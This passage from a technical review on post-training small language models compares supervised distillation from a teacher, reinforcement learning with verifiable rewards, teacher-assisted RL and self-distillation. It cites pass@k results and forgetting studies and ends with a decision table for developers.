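The teacher's strength and the amount of data probably explain most of the conflict. DeepSeek's students learned from hundreds of thousands of answers by a 671B reasoning model, while Javaheri and colleagues' students had one answer per question from a model of at most 14B. A developer with 10,000 prompts is closer to the second case. Even if each answer were 4,000 tokens long, 800,000 answers would cost $32,000 at the earlier example's price of $10 per million tokens. Most closed teachers would also leave out the full reasoning traces.

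The length of the answers also matters. Javaheri and colleagues cut off every test answer at 2,048 tokens, which suits students that write short solutions. When they switched the 7B student's teacher to Qwen3-14B, the student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, possibly because it had learned to write traces too long for the limit. They also report that a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning beat a distilled version of the same starting model, the reverse of DeepSeek's result. For this comparison, they used the same evaluation setup and easier tests than AIME.

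Results also vary between model families. Combining distillation with RLVR helped Gemma and Llama far more than Qwen, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning results on some Qwen models don't hold for other families.

Finally, the choice of measure can determine which method scores higher, because the two methods change the student's probabilities differently. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time. If a student gives the geometric solution a probability of 0.001, that solution alone adds about 3.5 to its average SFT loss, so training pushes it to learn both. RLVR gives a correct algebraic answer full reward, so the student can stop using geometry without losing reward.

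Javaheri and colleagues make this precise by imagining an ideal teacher $\pi^*$ that gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reverse KL divergence from the student $\pi$ to this teacher is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\beta}-H(\pi)+\text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the student's answers are. Reducing this divergence is the same as raising the average reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy. In ordinary RLVR, $\beta$ is usually zero or close to it, so little in the objective preserves variety. That favors pass@1 over pass@k. The spread-out probabilities that SFT encourages favor pass@k, though some of the probability lands on wrong answers.

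### Whether longer RLVR extends reach

Practice can still take a model beyond what it could do before, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step solution about twice in 100,000 attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise its accuracy to 95% per step. It would then complete the 30-step solution 21% of the time, although it had never received a reward for a problem that long.

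Several 2026 experiments found such gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Part of that could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row 60% of the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When RLVR used only problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. Training on easier problems lowered it. The hard problems could still provide a training signal because later attempts sometimes succeeded.

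However, longer training on hard problems can make a model worse at easier ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) extended such training from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model solved more and more of the problems that its starting version could not, but it could no longer solve some easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell as a result.

A change to the objective can also help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes the logarithm of the success rate $p$ instead of $p$, which multiplies each problem's influence by $1/p$. Relative to a problem solved half the time, one solved 2% of the time then counts 25 times as much as it otherwise would. After 1,000 steps of this training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved every problem that the starting model and an ordinary RLVR version could solve, plus three more. The starting model gave the new solutions a low probability, whereas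 Yue and colleagues had found that their RLVR model's answers were ones its starting model was likely to write.

The largest gain was outside mathematics, in *AuXSpec* (2026), where a 27B model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems after SFT and 96.3% after further reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version solved 33 problems that the SFT version did not, and missed one that the SFT version solved. The gap narrowed with more attempts, partly because so few problems remained unsolved. The same paper cites a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve most where the starting model is weak.

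Agents show a similar pattern over fewer attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a 106B open-weight model, to search for information. After three rounds, the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show what the starting model could never do, but the gain is large.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement in short runs came from learning the answer format, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

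RLVR on problems of mixed difficulty thus mostly makes a small model more reliable, and it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve. Training for longer on hard problems that the model occasionally solves can widen that range. Most of these experiments did not include a distilled student, so they don't show that RLVR widens the range as much as distillation from a strong teacher would.

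### Using a teacher during reinforcement learning

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to imitate first and then practice, which can also save computing time. In *RLiD* (2026), small agents chose each action from a menu. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours to succeed in 80% to 86% of games in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen2.5 students that copied a Qwen3.5 teacher's successful decisions succeeded in at least 99.3% of new games, and stayed at that level through a further 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. On a box-pushing puzzle, copying the teacher first cut the training iterations needed to reach the same level from about 1,000 to 150.

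A student can also get help from a teacher during training. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) let a 7B student distilled from R1 send a question to up to three copies of its teacher, QwQ-32B, during RLVR. The student could send all or part of the problem, then continue its attempt with the replies. If the final answer was correct, training reinforced the whole attempt, including the decision to query the teacher. The student answered the test problems without the teacher.

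The software gradually withdrew the teacher's help. At training step $s$, the student saw each reply with probability $1/s$, so by step 100 it saw only one in a hundred. Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to about seven and a half steps of full access, so the teacher's main contribution must have come near the beginning, when the student most needed examples of success. A developer paying for a closed teacher could draw the random number before making the call and avoid buying replies the student will never see.

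These are average accuracies over 32 attempts per problem on three mathematics competitions:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers, all parameters | 35.3 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers, small set of added parameters | 43.2 |
| RLVR alone | 59.2 |
| RLVR with help from a 14B teacher | 61.6 |
| RLVR with help from QwQ-32B, one copy at a time | 61.8 |
| RLVR with help from QwQ-32B, up to three copies at once | 64.1 |

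Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The teacher's help added about 3 points on each of the two AIME tests and 9 on the third competition. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it would work with a closed model.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses the teacher's probabilities instead, which rules out most closed teachers. The automatic check determines whether an attempt is good, and the teacher's probabilities determine which words in a good attempt get the most credit. For each token of a correct attempt, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's and limits the ratio to between 1/3 and 3. It then divides each ratio by the geometric mean of all the ratios to get a weight, which multiplies that token's share of the usual RLVR update. For example, if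 three tokens have ratios of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.67.

Wrong attempts get the ordinary RLVR penalty. If the teacher's ratios also applied to them, the words the teacher scored highest would receive the largest penalties. Removing this safeguard lowered a 4B student's average by 8.8 points.

The teacher in the main experiment was a Qwen3-8B model after RLVR, and the scores are averages over ten mathematics tests, in percent:

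| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | RLVR | Distilled reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 |

The 4B student matched its teacher, which also scored 59.0%. But the method failed when Wang and colleagues used a second 8B teacher, trained with a penalty on answer length. This teacher was almost as accurate, at 58.9%, and its answers were only 14% shorter, yet the 4B student's average fell to 56.9%, slightly below RLVR without a teacher. The likely reason is that the student still needed intermediate steps that the teacher could skip, and the teacher's probabilities gave those steps too little credit. A closed teacher's polished final answer might cause a similar problem in SFT, although this experiment did not test that.

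### Keeping old abilities

Training on the student's own text also tends to disturb its other abilities less. SFT makes its largest updates on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. The student rarely generates such tokens, so on-policy training mostly shifts probability among outputs the student already produces and tends to stay close to the original model.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, got this benefit from written demonstrations, without a reward. The student answers a prompt. A copy of the same model then reads the prompt together with a demonstration of a good answer, and computes probabilities for each token of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's. The copy's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's. The copy acts as the teacher, but all the outside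 information comes from the demonstration, which could be a closed model's answer.

The method depends on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with the matching one. The demonstration also changed the model's output less than SFT did, with a KL divergence from its normal behavior of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for SFT.

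When the 7B model learned science questions, tool use and medical questions one after another, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while SFT lost much of each skill once training on the next began. Self-distillation was also better at teaching facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the SFT model answered 80% of direct questions with every detail correct, and 80% of indirect ones that required it to use the facts. The corresponding figures for the self-distilled model were 89% and 98%.

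The most useful result for someone whose teacher model is closed comes from training on demonstrations without reasoning traces. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which normally reasons at length, scored 31.2% on medical questions. SFT on the demonstrations shortened its reasoning and lowered its score to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning.

Smaller students benefit less from self-distillation. On the science questions, it scored below SFT at 3B, four points above it at 7B and seven points above it at 14B. It took about four times as long as SFT. It also worked poorly for teaching long reasoning to models that didn't already reason at length, and students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even when the prompt included no text to refer to.

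On-policy training also does not guarantee that a model will keep its old abilities, as Piskorz and colleagues' results at a high learning rate showed. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each competing method's settings by its score on the new task, which may have made SFT forget more than necessary. Lowering the learning rate takes less compute than switching to on-policy training, so it is the better remedy to try first.

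### Choosing a method

The developer can choose between imitation and self-improvement by measuring how often the student already succeeds. A reasonable start is to sample 32 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and check them automatically where possible. The difference between pass@1 and pass@32 shows roughly how much RLVR could gain by making the student reliable at what it can already do. The thresholds below are rough, and no experiment has tested them as a decision rule.

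| Can a program check the answers? | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Above 80% | Near 100% | Find harder prompts, or don't train |
| Yes | Below 80% | At least 20 points higher | RLVR on prompts the student sometimes solves |
| Yes | Below 80% | Only slightly higher | SFT on teacher answers to the unsolved prompts, then measure again |
| No | Estimated by people on a sample | Not available | SFT on teacher answers, then preference pairs or grading by the teacher |

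Suppose that in 32 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, the student always solves 300, sometimes solves 450 and never solves 250. Its pass@32 is then 75%. If its pass@1 is 50%, RLVR could add up to 25 points without the student solving any of the 250. The developer can run RLVR on the 450 and buy teacher answers for the 250. At the earlier example's prices, four answers to each of the 250 would cost $10, or $40 if the provider also charges for 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens per answer. If the student solves some of the 250 after SFT, the developer can add those to the RLVR set. If it still solves none, shorter solutions or a larger student may help more than RLVR.

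A short trial is worthwhile before a long RLVR run, because a heavily trained student may have little left to gain. Woodward and colleagues, for example, could not improve Qwen3-4B-Thinking with RLVR. During a longer run, the developer should measure both pass@1 and pass@32 on held-out problems. If pass@32 falls while pass@1 rises, removing the easiest prompts from the training set may preserve more of the range of problems the student can solve. The test set should still include some easy problems to reveal forgetting.

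Pass@32 is meaningless for yes-or-no decisions such as home-care scheduling, because a model can pass by guessing. SFT is the better first step for these tasks, and RLVR is worth trying only if the developer has enough human decisions to check the model's answers against. Where nobody can check the answers and the student must keep its other skills, self-distillation from the teacher's answers suits models of 7B or more. Smaller students are safer with SFT at a low learning rate.
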